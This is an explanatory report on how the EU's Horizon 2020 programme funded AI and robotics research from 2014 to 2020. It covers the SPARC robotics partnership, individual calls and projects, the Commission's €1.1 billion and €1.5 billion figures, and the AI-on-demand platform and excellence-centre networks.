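# Artificial intelligence funding in Horizon 2020, 2014–2020

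## How Horizon 2020 paid for AI before it was a priority, 2014–2017

Horizon 2020 was the European Union's research and innovation funding programme for 2014–2020. Universities, companies and public bodies applied for grants, mostly in consortia from several countries, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, chose which proposals to fund. Artificial intelligence had no section or budget of its own when the programme opened, but the Commission funded AI research under headings such as robotics, big data and early-stage science. In April 2018, the Commission put its AI funding for 2014–2017 at about €1.1 billion and promised around €1.5 billion for 2018–2020.

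A funding figure can be the amount the Commission has announced it intends to spend over several years, the budget offered in a call for proposals, or the grant a consortium has won. For 2014–2017, all three are easiest to follow in robotics, which had an industry association, a published plan and its own numbered calls.

### Pillars, topics and grants

Horizon 2020 had three pillars. Excellent Science contained the European Research Council, which funds frontier research, along with training fellowships, research infrastructures and Future and Emerging Technologies (FET), the branch for early, high-risk work. Industrial Leadership covered information and communication technologies (ICT), nanotechnology, biotechnology and space. Societal Challenges was organised around seven problems, including health, food, energy, transport and security, and funded ICT where it could help with one of them.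 Skordas (2013), in *ICT in the LEIT Priority of HORIZON 2020*, described the first two pillars for applicants shortly before the launch.

Every two or three years the Commission published a work programme for each part of Horizon 2020. Each work programme was essentially a list of numbered topics that consortia could apply to. A topic described a problem, the scope of the work, the impact the Commission hoped for and the type of grant. The Commission chose the winning proposals with the help of independent experts. The first robotics topic drew 154 proposals, of which only 17 were funded.

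The two most important types of grant here are research and innovation actions and coordination and support actions. Research and innovation actions fund the development of new knowledge or technology, from basic to applied research. Coordination and support actions fund supporting activities such as networking, standards, outreach and competitions. Robotics also used innovation actions, in which a consortium tests existing technology close to the market. In the first robotics topic, the EU's share of the costs was 100% for research and innovation actions and 70% for innovation actions, according to *Robotics projects resulting from H2020* (2015), a Commission document.

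### Cognitive systems before 2014

The EU had been funding AI for a decade when Horizon 2020, its eighth multi-year research framework programme, began in 2014. AI had featured in the framework programmes since 2004 and "with a specific focus on robotics", according to *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the communication that set out the European Commission's AI strategy. The date fits the history of the Commission's robotics unit. Puente-Rodero, a programme officer in the unit, wrote in *Horizon 2020 ICT Robotics Work Programme 2016–2017* (2016) that it was a little over eleven years old and that its emphasis under the sixth and seventh framework programmes had been on perceiving, understanding and acting. This field was usually called cognitive systems, meaning machines that make some sense of what their sensors detect and act on it, whereas an ordinary factory robot repeats a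 fixed movement.

By the end of the seventh programme, in 2013, robotics was a sizeable field of EU funding. *About SPARC*, by the industry association euRobotics, reports some 130 projects, about 500 organisations and €536 million in direct grants, plus around €170 million for other work with a robotics element. *EU Funding Priorities in robotics in Horizon 2020*, by the Commission officials Rouhana and Paindaveine, gives a slightly higher figure of more than €550 million.

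Their slides also show that universities' share of participants in robotics projects fell from 67% in 2007 to 46% by 2013, while companies' share doubled from 15% to about 30%. The share of research centres barely changed, so the companies' gain came almost entirely from the universities.

Horizon 2020 went further in the same direction. In its *Robotics and Autonomous Systems 2016 & 2017 Questions & Answers* (2015), the European Commission told applicants that industry now had "a far greater role to play" than in earlier robotics programmes. Applicants could still propose research on cognitive systems if it bore directly on robots or autonomous systems, but neuroscience was welcome only as prior inspiration. Groups whose work on machine perception or reasoning was unrelated to robots or autonomous systems therefore had to seek funding elsewhere in the programme.

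### The SPARC partnership

euRobotics came into being on 17 September 2012, when 35 organisations founded it so that the robotics field would have a legal body able to sign a contract with the Commission. The contract followed on 17 December 2013, with the signatures of Neelie Kroes, a vice-president of the Commission, and Bernd Liepert, the association's president. It created SPARC, a public-private partnership: the association would help to set the research topics and industry would invest alongside the EU's grants.

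The two sides launched SPARC publicly in June 2014 at a trade fair in Munich. The EU was to put in €700 million by 2020 and industry €2.1 billion. The Commission's launch text, which appeared as Robohub's *EU launches world's largest civilian robotics programme* (2014), promised more than 240,000 new jobs and a rise in Europe's share of the world robotics market to 42%, from a starting point of about 32%. Rouhana and Paindaveine broke the market target down:

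| Market in 2020 | Expected size | Target for Europe's share |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | €43 billion | 35% |
| Professional service robots (healthcare, environment, agriculture) | €16 billion | 65% |
| Consumer robots (vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers) | €2.4 billion | 20% |
| All robotics | about €62 billion | 42% |

These are industrial policy goals. SPARC had no headline target for what machines should be able to perceive or decide, which an AI research programme might have set. Officials presented the €700 million as a ceiling for seven years ("up to", in their slides), with a further €150–250 million for robotics in other parts of Horizon 2020. The €2.1 billion was spending that industry promised in advance. Years later, auditors examined how much private investment the partnerships had actually brought in.

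### From research agenda to call

Members of euRobotics and some outside experts sat in 25 topic groups, each covering a technology or a market such as farming or healthcare. The groups identified gaps and proposed milestones. The association used their output in two documents, a Strategic Research Agenda for the general reader and a more technical Multi-Annual Roadmap, which it updated every year. SPARC used the roadmap to recommend to the Commission what to fund and with which type of project. The Commission then wrote the work programme, ran the call for proposals and signed the grants.

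The first topic, ICT-23-2014, opened on 11 December 2013, six days before the SPARC contract was signed. Its text already referred to research "implementing the Strategic Research Agenda" of euRobotics, which it described as the private partner in a future partnership. Ideal-ist's *Robotics*, a page that reproduces the official call, lists the priority markets as manufacturing, commercial, civil and agriculture. Projects had to improve abilities such as perception, manipulation, decisional autonomy and "cognitive ability". The budget was €74 million: €57 million for research and innovation actions, €12 million for innovation actions and €5 million for pre-commercial procurement, in which public bodies pay companies to develop something they would like to buy.

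ICT-24-2015 followed a year later with €80 million. The priority markets changed to healthcare, consumer and transport. According to Ideal-ist's *Robotics* page for the topic, the Commission stated in the call that it based its priorities on input from the partnership. The call drew 193 proposals. It also allowed for coordination actions, including one to strengthen the links between cognitive systems and robotics, which was about the closest the old research line then came to having its own heading.

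For 2016–2017 the Commission split robotics into four topics. ICT-25 covered open research and applications with end users. ICT-26 covered system abilities, development tools and sites where companies could test robots. ICT-27 funded work on further abilities, small firms, benchmarks and safety certification, and ICT-28 paid for competitions, standards and outreach. The Commission dropped the priority markets, added autonomous systems such as unmanned vehicles, and said it had relied on the SPARC roadmap more than before. Puente-Rodero told applicants they had to show how their proposals contributed to the roadmap.

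| Call year | Robotics topics | Budget on offer | New projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ICT-23-2014 | €74 million | 17 |
| 2015 | ICT-24-2015 | €80 million | 21, with smart-factory projects from a separate call |
| 2016 | ICT-25 (first round), ICT-26 | €72 million | 17, one of them from Societal Challenges |
| 2017 | ICT-25 (second round), ICT-27, ICT-28 | €85 million | 18 |

Over the four years, the robotics topics offered about €311 million, and the field gained about 70 projects. The project counts for the middle two years come from euRobotics' *New robotics projects from 2015 announced* and Robohub's *New Horizon 2020 robotics projects* (2017). The count for the last year is the number of projects in euRobotics' *Robotics projects funded by Horizon2020* that started in January or February 2018.

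A Commission progress report put the robotics partnership's grants in the first two years at €190 million, according to Tobe (2016) in *EU's Horizon 2020 has funded $179 million in robotics PPPs* (the dollar figure in the headline does not agree with the article's text). The two robotics topics had offered only €154 million in that time, so the Commission was probably also counting robotics grants from other calls. Of the partnerships Tobe mentions, only the one for 5G mobile networks received more, with €260 million.

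The euRobotics association had no part in judging proposals, and applicants did not have to be members. Puente-Rodero said membership carried one advantage, an "opportunity to be involved in shaping future funding directions". That advantage was considerable, because the industry-led association had a strong say in the topics of the competition, and a line of research that interested none of its topic groups was less likely to be included.

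### A pepper picker and an eye surgeon's assistant

The first 17 projects were 13 research and innovation actions and four innovation actions, according to *Robotics gets celebrated with 17 new projects under H2020*, an article on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research results. None was a procurement project, although the topic's budget included €5 million set aside for procurement. Among the research projects, RobDREAM aimed to let robots improve their skills during idle time, and RoMaNS aimed to clean up nuclear waste.

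SWEEPER, an innovation action, set out to build a robot that harvests sweet peppers in greenhouses. Wageningen University and Research Centre in the Netherlands led the €4 million project, according to IMV Europe's *H2020 project underway to develop sweet pepper harvesting robot*. SWEEPER reused hardware and software from CROPS, a project of the seventh framework programme. The team mounted an arm on a self-driving platform, with a camera and a vibrating knife at the end of the arm. It then added a deep-learning program, which learns to recognise images from examples, so that the arm could approach each fruit from the best side.

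CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* reports a trial at a commercial grower in which the robot tried to pick 262 peppers. In a normal crop, it harvested 18% of the ripe fruit and took 24 seconds for each, compared with 6% and 106 seconds for its predecessor from CROPS. The harvest rate rose to 61% when people first pruned away leaves and fruit clusters and the team counted only a single row of plants. The robot was still far from replacing a human picker, but the team thought a fully autonomous harvester should be viable within five to ten years.

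EurEyeCase, also an innovation action, had a maximum grant of €2.65 million. Led by KU Leuven in Belgium, its partners developed robotic assistance for retinal surgery, in which a surgeon may have to insert a needle into a blocked vein, a task at the limit of human dexterity. They made a force-sensing needle that signals when it enters the vein, an optical probe that measures the distance to the retina, and software that identifies blood vessels in camera images. According to CORDIS's *Use Case for European Robotics in Ophthalmologic Micro−Surgery*, surgeons used the probes on five patients after tests in animals, receiving the distance feedback by sight, sound or touch. The experiment tested feasibility, and five patients are far too few to show whether the tools improve surgical outcomes.

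Both projects include what most people would now call AI, as one component alongside grippers, needles, platforms and safety work. Nobody recorded what share of each grant went to AI.

### AI money outside the robotics calls

FET was the route to funding most open to new ideas. FET Open took about 40% of the FET budget, and *A guide to ICT-related activities in WP2018-20*, a Commission overview for applicants, describes it as "entirely non-prescriptive" about technology. Groups with ideas in machine learning competed with groups from every other science, so the Commission could not have known beforehand how much of that budget would go to AI. In FET Proactive, by contrast, the Commission chose promising areas itself. In 2018, one small topic was for building a research community in neuromorphic computing, hardware modelled on the brain. The largest FET ventures were the Flagships. Two had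 been running since 2013, one on graphene and the other the Human Brain Project, an effort to map the human brain.

Within the ICT work programme, big data had its own topics and public-private partnership. Other topics covered "cracking the language barrier" and natural interaction between people and computers. Other parts of Horizon 2020 paid for robots and autonomous machines directly. The Commission's guidance for 2016–2017 lists €20 million for a pilot with autonomous vehicles, €18 million for space robotics, €8 million for robots in small-scale manufacturing and €7 million for precision farming. In health, the work ranged from surgery to rehabilitation.

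The European Research Council may have been the biggest source of AI funding. It had invested more than €2 billion in AI research since 2007, according to ERA Portal Austria (2024). That period starts seven years before Horizon 2020 and extends past its end, so the sum cannot be compared directly with the Commission's figure for 2014–2017. But it suggests that a lot of AI research was happening in a part of the programme where scientists chose their own subjects and no work programme mentioned AI.

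### What the €1.1 billion included

In its 2018 communication, the Commission put AI-related research and innovation under Horizon 2020 in 2014–2017 at around €1.1 billion. This covered robotics, big data, health, rehabilitation, transport and space-oriented research, and a shorter Commission presentation of the same figure also included future and emerging technologies (FET). After the word "Additionally", the communication listed some initiatives that the Commission considered "key for AI": neuromorphic chips, high-performance computers, and the flagships on quantum technologies and the human brain. The Commission thus included FET in the figure but listed the FET flagships separately. It did not name the European Research Council in either group.

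The €1.1 billion total has no breakdown by area, but the share for robotics can be roughly estimated. The dedicated robotics topics offered €311 million, and the four related topics in farming, manufacturing, vehicles and space offered another €53 million. If the Commission granted all of it, robotics received about a third of the total. The rest must have come mostly from areas where the call names make the link to AI less obvious.

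The Commission calculated the €1.1 billion total afterwards, and nobody had set such a budget in 2013. A late draft of the first ICT programme, the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2014* (2013), contains 39 numbered topics, none with artificial intelligence in its title. The programme divided the field by industry, application and type of system, and AI cut across all of these. By the 2018–2020 work programme, there was a topic titled "Artificial Intelligence", with €20 million for its first round.

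CORDIS filed projects under the same divisions. It lists SWEEPER under "Advanced interfaces and robots: Robotics and smart spaces". The words "deep learning" appear in the record only as a subject label, which a partly automatic process assigns from the project's description. To add up AI spending, someone had to go through the grants and decide case by case which ones counted.

The communication defined AI broadly, as systems that analyse their surroundings and act with some autonomy towards a goal, and gave advanced robots, autonomous cars and drones as examples. Under that definition, nearly every SPARC project qualifies in full, including the money for test sites, safety certificates and competitions. A stricter definition would include the pepper harvester's image recognition but not its knife. The European Court of Auditors later arrived at a lower total for the same years. In 2024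 it found that the Commission still had no "accurate overview" of the AI projects it had funded, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

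## The April 2018 communication and the €1.5 billion commitment

The Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* on 25 April 2018. A communication sets out policy and has no legal force, so the €1.5 billion it pledged for 2018–2020 was a statement of intent. To spend it, the Commission still had to write topics into the work programme, get the member states' approval and attract good proposals.

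### The year before the pledge

In May 2017 the Commission reviewed its Digital Single Market strategy, a plan for removing barriers to digital trade within the EU, and argued that Europe should aim for a leading position in AI. National leaders took up the subject in September at a digital summit organised by Estonia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. In October the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. The leaders wanted urgency, but also high standards of data protection and ethics.

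Twenty-four member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI on 10 April 2018. Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania had joined by December. The declaration was non-binding, but Stix (2021), in a survey of the EU's AI policy, considers it a serious sign that governments intended to work together. The Commission needed their cooperation because most of the money in its plan would have to come from national budgets and companies.

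The European Commission argued for higher spending by comparing Europe with its competitors. Using estimates by the consultancy McKinsey, it put private investment in AI in 2016 at €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and only €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe. The US government spent around €970 million on unclassified AI research that year. The Commission had no comparable total for China and cited the country's goal of global leadership by 2030 and a planned €1.7 billion technology park in Beijing. Science|Business' *EU to boost artificial intelligence research spend to €1.5B* (2018) presented the pledge as a first step towards catching up with both countries.

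The American research figure is more than three times what Horizon 2020 was spending on AI each year, but this exaggerates the gap, because most public research money in Europe is national. France alone had just announced €1.5 billion over five years. The Commission counted 32 European institutions among the world's 100 most cited in AI research, against 30 American and 15 Chinese ones, and did not think European science was weak. It was concerned that European companies invested too little and adopted the technology too slowly, which helps to explain why so much of the plan dealt with access to AI and its use.

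### What the Commission promised for research

The Commission promised to support basic and industrial research, with applications in fields such as health, automated driving, farming, manufacturing, energy and public administration. It would strengthen centres of AI excellence and encourage them to work together. For companies and public bodies without AI specialists, it promised an AI-on-demand platform, a single online access point for data, computing power, tools and algorithms. More than 400 existing Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres where firms can get technical advice, would help people use it. The Commission also promised sites for testing AI products in healthcare, transport, infrastructure inspection, food production and flexible manufacturing.

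Part of the research money was not earmarked for AI. The Commission expected the European Research Council to fund fundamental research on scientific merit alone. It also expected AI to feature in many projects under the European Innovation Council pilot, which had €2.7 billion for 2018–2020 to support risky, market-creating ideas. As with FET Open, proposals from any field could win this money, so any amount the €1.5 billion included for such grants was a forecast.

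The communication places some of the more technical research aims under the EU budget for 2021–2027, including explainable AI (whose decisions people can understand), unsupervised machine learning, and methods that need less data or energy. The €1.5 billion was aimed more at applications, shared infrastructure and uptake.

### Where the 70% comes from

The Commission described the pledge as an average of €500 million a year and an increase of around 70%. The percentage only makes sense as a comparison of annual averages, because the earlier period was a year longer. The total rose by 36%, from €1.1 billion to €1.5 billion.

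The annual figures do not show a 70% increase either. Spread over four years, €1.1 billion is €275 million a year, and an increase from that to €500 million is about 82%. A 70% increase would require a starting point of about €294 million a year, or nearly €1.18 billion for 2014–2017, which would round to €1.2 billion.

The Commission gave no annual baseline in the communication. In a November 2018 note, *Current and upcoming EU actions and funding related to AI*, its robotics and AI unit cited the €1.1 billion and the 70% together without showing the calculation. A month later, the Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) repeated the percentage "compared to 2014-2017", also without a baseline.

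Rounding could explain the difference. If the exact totals were, say, €1.14 billion and €1.47 billion, they would round to the published sums and the increase would be 72%. The discrepancy therefore doesn't suggest that anyone inflated the figures, and the Commission chose the lower percentage. But without the baseline, nobody outside the Commission can check the calculation or whether it covered the same kinds of project in both periods.

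### Money from the existing budget

A footnote to the communication states that the actions would come from the Horizon 2020 work programme and "within the current financial programming envelope". The Commission would therefore find the €1.5 billion within the sums already planned for Horizon 2020, without adding to the EU's research budget, so any AI funding not already planned would reduce the money available for other work. The footnote also made the pledge subject to future revisions of the work programme, which go through a committee of member-state representatives.

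The overall Horizon 2020 budget was also growing. The general introduction to the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* (2017) gives about €13 billion for 2014–2015, €16 billion for 2016–2017 and €30 billion for 2018–2020. The annual average therefore rose by 38%, from €7.25 billion in the first four years to €10 billion in the last three. If AI had kept its share of the programme, it would have received about €1.14 billion in 2018–2020. By this measure, the pledge shifted roughly €360 million towards AI, assuming that the three sums cover the same parts of Horizon 2020.

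Only part of the €1.5 billion was therefore new funding for AI, and none of it was an addition to the EU budget. The communication also mentions a separate investment of at least €500 million through the European Fund for Strategic Investments, which uses public guarantees to attract private capital.

### How €1.5 billion became €20 billion

The Commission's wider target covered all public and private investment in AI research and development in the EU. Nobody had measured the 2017 level directly. The Commission estimated it at €4–5 billion by assuming that governments and companies spent a similar share of their ICT research budgets on AI as it had spent of its own since 2014, about 13%. Most of the total was business spending, so the estimate depends heavily on companies having had similar priorities to a public research programme. The Commission found the result consistent with McKinsey's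 estimates.

The Commission then reasoned that if member states and the rest of the private sector made "similar investment efforts", total investment would reach around €7 billion a year. It did not publish this calculation, but a 70% increase on a little over €4 billion gives that figure. Over three years, that comes to €21 billion, hence the Commission's figure of "more than EUR 20 billion by the end of 2020".

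| Source of money | 2018–2020 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 2020 | €1.5 billion | €0.5 billion |
| Existing public-private partnerships | €2.5 billion | about €0.8 billion |
| Member states and other private investors (the remainder) | about €17 billion | about €5.7 billion |
| Total | about €21 billion | about €7 billion |

The Commission controlled only the funding in the first row, about 7% of the total. But the target was less ambitious than it sounds, because Europe would have invested €12–15 billion over the three years at the estimated 2017 level. If the target is taken as €20 billion, it required an additional €5–8 billion.

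The €2.5 billion in the second row is the amount that the Commission expected its grants to "trigger" under existing partnerships, such as those for robotics and big data, so it is chiefly a forecast of company spending. It is easily confused with two other sums. Horizon 2020's own AI funding for all seven years comes to €2.6 billion (€1.1 billion plus €1.5 billion), which some people round to €2.5 billion. The Commission also proposed €2.5 billion for AI under Digital Europe, a separate programme for 2021–2027. The partnership money can be added to the €1.5 billion, but adding it to Horizon 2020's seven-year total mixes private with public money and two different periods.

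### AI in successive work programmes

The Commission had started planning for AI well before the communication. Its *Scoping Paper for Horizon 2020 work programme 2018-2020* refers to autumn 2016 as in the future, so officials must have written it at least a year and a half before the pledge. The paper proposed AI as a "new priority", with research on core technologies such as machine learning and applied work on cars, drones, healthcare and farming.

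In the Commission's programme, adopted on 27 October 2017, this had become a single topic, ICT-26-2018-2020, "Artificial Intelligence". *A guide to ICT-related activities in WP2018-20* places it under the Next Generation Internet, which also covered interactive technologies and the internet of things. In the general introduction, the Commission gave big data, the internet of things, 5G and high-performance computing as examples of digital technologies but did not name AI.

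The ICT-26 call aimed to build the AI-on-demand platform. In *AI in Europe*, a set of slides for applicants from December 2017, Huet, who was deputy head of the Commission's robotics and AI unit, called the platform the strategy for dealing with scattered European expertise, heavy investment abroad and unused potential at home. The communication describes much the same problems. The call closed on 17 April 2018, according to Ideal-ist's *Artificial Intelligence*, eight days before the Commission announced that it would support the development of such a platform.

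The European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* (2018) dates from 24 July, three months after the communication. ICT-26 was still one topic under the Next Generation Internet. The introduction listed the main areas as the digitising of industry, high-performance computing, big data and cloud, 5G and the Next Generation Internet. The Commission had updated the plans for 2019 but left those for 2020 provisional, to be settled the following year.

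The change came with the 2020 calls. In both the May 2019 draft and the 2 July 2019 version of the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* (2019), the first heading in the main ICT call is "Artificial Intelligence and Technologies for Digitising European Industry and Economy".

| Version | Where AI stands in the ICT programme |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | One topic under Next Generation Internet |
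| July 2018 | One topic under Next Generation Internet |
| July 2019 | In the first heading of the main call |

The €1.5 billion covered 2018 to 2020, but by the time of the communication the calls for 2018 were largely over and those for 2019 were well advanced. Only 2020 was still fully open, so the pledge took more than a year to become visible in the structure of the programme.

### The Coordinated Plan of December 2018

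In April, the Commission promised to agree a joint plan with the member states by the end of the year, and it presented one on 7 December. Norway and Switzerland also took part. The Commission's press release, *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence* (2018), lists four areas for joint action: investment, data, talent and trust.

The plan kept the Horizon 2020 commitment at €1.5 billion. The Commission added a smaller goal of mobilising €100 million in 2020 for companies working on AI and blockchain, using existing instruments that included Horizon 2020. It also noted its proposal to spend at least €1 billion a year on AI after 2020 from Digital Europe and the next research programme, Horizon Europe.

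The larger changes concerned coordination. The European Commission encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy, including its level of investment, by mid-2019. At the time, only France, Finland, Sweden, the UK and Germany had a dedicated strategy. The Commission and the member states would review the plan every year. The robotics and big data partnerships had separate research agendas but were to work on a common AI agenda, with others from industry and research joining later. This joint agenda might offer more than the SPARC roadmap had to research groups whose work fell between robotics and data.

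The plan also shows that the governments had agreed on little about how to measure investment. They were to identify "relevant investment parameters" in 2019, a year after the Commission had set the €20 billion target and with one year left to meet it. The long-term goal was also slightly weaker than before. In April the Commission had wanted more than €20 billion a year over the decade after 2020. By December it wanted investment to rise progressively to that level during the decade. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition* (2024) used the stricter reading of €20 billion in each year.

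### A new priority or a new name

There is good evidence that part of the pledge was existing plans under a new name. *H2020 ICT Work Programme 2018-2020*, which Dublin City University staff compiled from a September 2017 draft, lists the topics and budgets for 2018 and 2019. The budgets for robotics, big data and AI total about €390 million. The Commission counted robotics and big data as AI funding, so more than a quarter of the €1.5 billion was probably already planned seven months before the pledge, even without counting health, transport or early-stage research.

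The first topic under the 2019 heading, "Robotics in Application Areas and Coordination & Support", also closely resembles one that the Commission had previously listed under the digitising of industry. In a December 2018 factsheet on its AI investment, the European Commission (2018) named cognitive systems, robotics, big data and emerging technologies alongside AI. The funding had gone to much the same areas since 2014.

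The main evidence for a real change is the amount of money promised. The European Commission's *A guide to ICT-related activities in Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-20* (2017) put ICT research at roughly €6 billion for the three years. At the earlier share of 13%, AI would have received about €780 million, and the Commission promised nearly twice as much. The comparison is rough because some AI projects were outside ICT, but the gap is large. The 2020 programme also included a topic for networks of AI excellence centres, which had no counterpart in the 2018 version.

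The scoping paper suggests that AI was becoming a priority before the communication. This supports the claim that priorities changed, but weakens the claim that the communication caused the change. For 2018 and much of 2019, the Commission was mostly adding up the AI funding in calls it had already designed. It had time to design new calls for 2020, and it did so. Relabelling existing work as AI would not by itself have inflated the 70% increase, because the €1.1 billion for the first period already included robotics and big data. The increase would be misleading only if the Commission counted more generously in the second period than in the first, and it published no list of projects for either figure that would show whether it did.

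## The main AI topics of 2018–2020 and the projects they funded

The Commission turned its pledge of €1.5 billion into grants through the topics of the 2018–2020 work programme. These were the main ones on AI and robotics:

| Topic | Open for proposals | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT-26-2018-2020, Artificial Intelligence | 31 October 2017 – 17 April 2018 | €20 million | Build the AI-on-demand platform |
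| ICT-38-2020, AI for manufacturing | 9 July 2019 – 16 January 2020 | €48 million, of which €47 million for research | Bring AI into factories |
| ICT-46-2020, Robotics in application areas | 19 November 2019 – 17 June 2020 | €86 million | Develop core robot technologies and run large pilots |
| ICT-47-2020, Promising robotics applications | 19 November 2019 – 17 June 2020 | €20 million | Work on hard problems in movement, materials and sensing |
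| ICT-48-2020, AI excellence centres | 9 July 2019 – 13 November 2019 | €50 million | Link research centres in networks |
| ICT-49-2020, AI-on-demand platform | 19 November 2019 – 17 June 2020 | €30 million | Improve the platform and bring in more users |
| SU-AI01-2020, Research roadmap | 12 March 2020 – 27 August 2020 | €1.5 million | Plan research on AI for law enforcement |
| SU-AI02-2020, AI tools for law enforcement | 12 March 2020 – 27 August 2020 | €17 million | Build tools for the police and protect them from attack |
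| SU-AI03-2020, Human and ethical aspects | 12 March 2020 – 27 August 2020 | €1.5 million | Study the social, legal and ethical side of police AI |

Most of these details come from the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020 5.i. Information and Communication Technologies* (2019) and *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020 Secure societies*. According to Ideal-ist's *Artificial Intelligence on demand platform*, the Commission later raised the budget of ICT-49 from €20 million to €30 million and, because of the Covid-19 pandemic, moved the deadline for ICT-46, ICT-47 and ICT-49 from April to June 2020.

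The nine topics offered about €274 million, less than a fifth of the pledge. Two robotics topics with a March 2019 deadline, ICT-09 and ICT-10, offered another €92 million. For 2020, the European Commission estimated AI and robotics funding in the ICT programme at close to €400 million, including pilots in smart hospitals and automated driving, and innovation hubs for small firms. It expected other parts of Horizon 2020 to add at least about €120 million.

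### Robotics and manufacturing

Robotics still had the most money. In ICT-46, the Commission asked research projects to work on one of four core technologies, the first of which was "AI and Cognition". This gave the older research on cognitive systems its own heading within robotics. About half of the budget was for pilots in food production and in agile manufacturing, where a factory can switch quickly between products. ICT-47 offered smaller grants, of €2–3 million, for problems such as building robots a few millimetres long that can power themselves for hours, or robots that handle objects faster than people can.

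Applicants to ICT-38 had to test their technology in at least two realistic manufacturing settings. The Commission suggested uses such as planning production and predicting product quality, and wanted the human worker to stay in control.

These topics drew far more proposals than they could fund. Ideal-ist reports 136 research proposals for ICT-46, which had €41.5 million for research projects. At the suggested €6–7 million per project, that was enough for about six, or fewer than one in twenty of the proposals. ICT-38 drew 73 research proposals for perhaps nine or ten grants. The odds were much better for the excellence-centre networks, with 14 proposals for up to four places, although each bid required a much larger consortium.

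### AI4EU and the first platform

The Commission created ICT-26 because European AI expertise was scattered, and companies outside the technology sector had no obvious place to look for it. Applicants had to build the AI-on-demand platform, connect it to existing data and computing resources, and help people use it. They also had to do research to fill gaps in the technology and write a research agenda for European AI.

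Huet's slides describe a single €20 million project involving Europe's major laboratories and companies. Huet told applicants that the Commission did not want a standard research project, a small consortium, a single application or a monolithic system. It also did not want a "simple repository" of software and data, because the service offered to users was the key part.

The winner was AI4EU, led by the French technology company Thales. It started in 2019 and had 80 partners in 21 countries, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *AI4EU*. The topic's €20 million would average €250,000 per partner. The consortium could pass up to €3 million of the total to outside projects, in amounts of €50,000–200,000, so that small firms and other newcomers could try the platform.

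According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, by the end of 2021 the platform had a community website with news, events and a catalogue of 89 assets. A second part, AI4EU Experiments, was built on Acumos, an open-source framework from the Linux Foundation, and let users combine separate AI tools into one application. Users could search the platform's content along with scientific indexes and other public sources. The platform could also exchange material with six other platforms, including the machine-learning site OpenML. The consortium ran eight industrial pilots, set up an ethics observatory and created an AI4EU Foundation to keep the platform going after the grant.

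There is little evidence of the platform's use. CORDIS reports that 41 solution providers from a support scheme for small firms and start-ups had tested it, which is a useful trial but a small one for a service meant to mobilise the whole European AI community. *From fragmented to connected*, a later article in the European Commission's research magazine, says that until recently researchers had "no widely used common gateway" for sharing tools, data and computing power, although ICT-26 had been meant to provide one.

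### The platform after AI4EU

The Commission had planned a second round from the start. For ICT-49 it asked for projects of up to €5 million that would bring in users from outside the technology sector, and 39 consortia applied. Ideal-ist lists six resulting projects: AI4Copernicus, AIPlan4EU, DIH4AI, StairwAI, I-NERGY and BonsAPPs. Each project had to set aside at least €2 million for small experiments by outside organisations, aimed mainly at small companies and low-tech sectors.

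In 2022, the Commission opened a call under Digital Europe to deploy the platform more widely. No proposal reached the quality threshold, so the Commission reopened the call in 2023.

Two projects have since run the platform. AI4Europe, led by University College Cork, had €9 million from Horizon Europe and worked mainly for researchers from June 2022 to December 2025. DeployAI, coordinated by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, has €28 million from Digital Europe for January 2024 to December 2027 and is meant to bring the platform to industry and public bodies. Including ICT-26 and ICT-49, funding for the platform and projects to extend its use totals about €87 million.

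The current version works largely as a search engine. It collects entries from other sites, such as OpenML and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and does not store most of the resources itself. Users can also build an AI workflow through a visual interface and run experiments, with links to European supercomputers.

In a December 2025 press release, the AI-on-Demand Platform (2025) reported more than 2,000 users in 70 countries and 1,022,256 resources. The release also mentions a community in more than 200 countries, although the United Nations has only 193 member states. According to the release, the community contributed the resources, but that would be about 500 per user. The platform more likely collected most of them automatically from other sites. The number of users is the better measure of success, and 2,000 is low after seven years.

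DeployAI has been the platform's main source of EU money since AI4Europe ended. Its grant has a year left, so it is again unclear who will pay for the platform in the long term. Applicants to ICT-26 already had to address this question.

### The excellence-centre networks

The Commission justified ICT-48 much as it did ICT-26, although ICT-26 was meant to connect laboratories to users and ICT-48 was meant to connect them to each other. In the ICT-48 call, which CORDIS reproduces in *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the Commission describes Europe's research efforts as scattered and says that the best teams should join forces.

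The call closed on 13 November 2019. The Commission chose four networks and a fifth project, VISION, to coordinate them:

| Project | Coordinator | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | Linköping University, Sweden | Scientific foundations of trustworthy AI |
| HumanE-AI-Net | German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) | AI that enhances human intelligence and does not replace it |
| AI4Media | Centre for Research and Technology Hellas, Greece | AI for the media and its effects on society |
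| ELISE | Aalto University, Finland | Machine learning |
| VISION | Leiden University, Netherlands | Coordination of the four networks |

The networks shared €48 million, about €12 million each, and VISION received €2 million. Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe's AI excellence* confirms the €12 million for ELISE and adds that ELISE had the top score in the call.

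A network grant paid for people to work together. Each network had to agree on a common research agenda, run joint projects and exchanges between laboratories, show its progress on practical problems, and train doctoral and postdoctoral researchers with industry. It also had to show that it had access to data, computing power and equipment, and to share its results through the AI-on-demand platform. It could use up to 20% of the grant to involve outside laboratories. VISION's tasks included organising joint events and helping universities find AI courses suited to master's students in other fields.

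The €12 million was small for this work. TAILOR had 55 partners, according to CRIL's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, and ran from September 2020 to August 2024, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *TAILOR*. An even split would give each partner about €218,000, or €55,000 a year. In many countries that is less than the cost of one full-time researcher. This amount can pay for visits, workshops, a shared doctoral student or a short joint project, but not for much expansion of a laboratory.

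### CLAIRE, ELLIS and the "seed funding"

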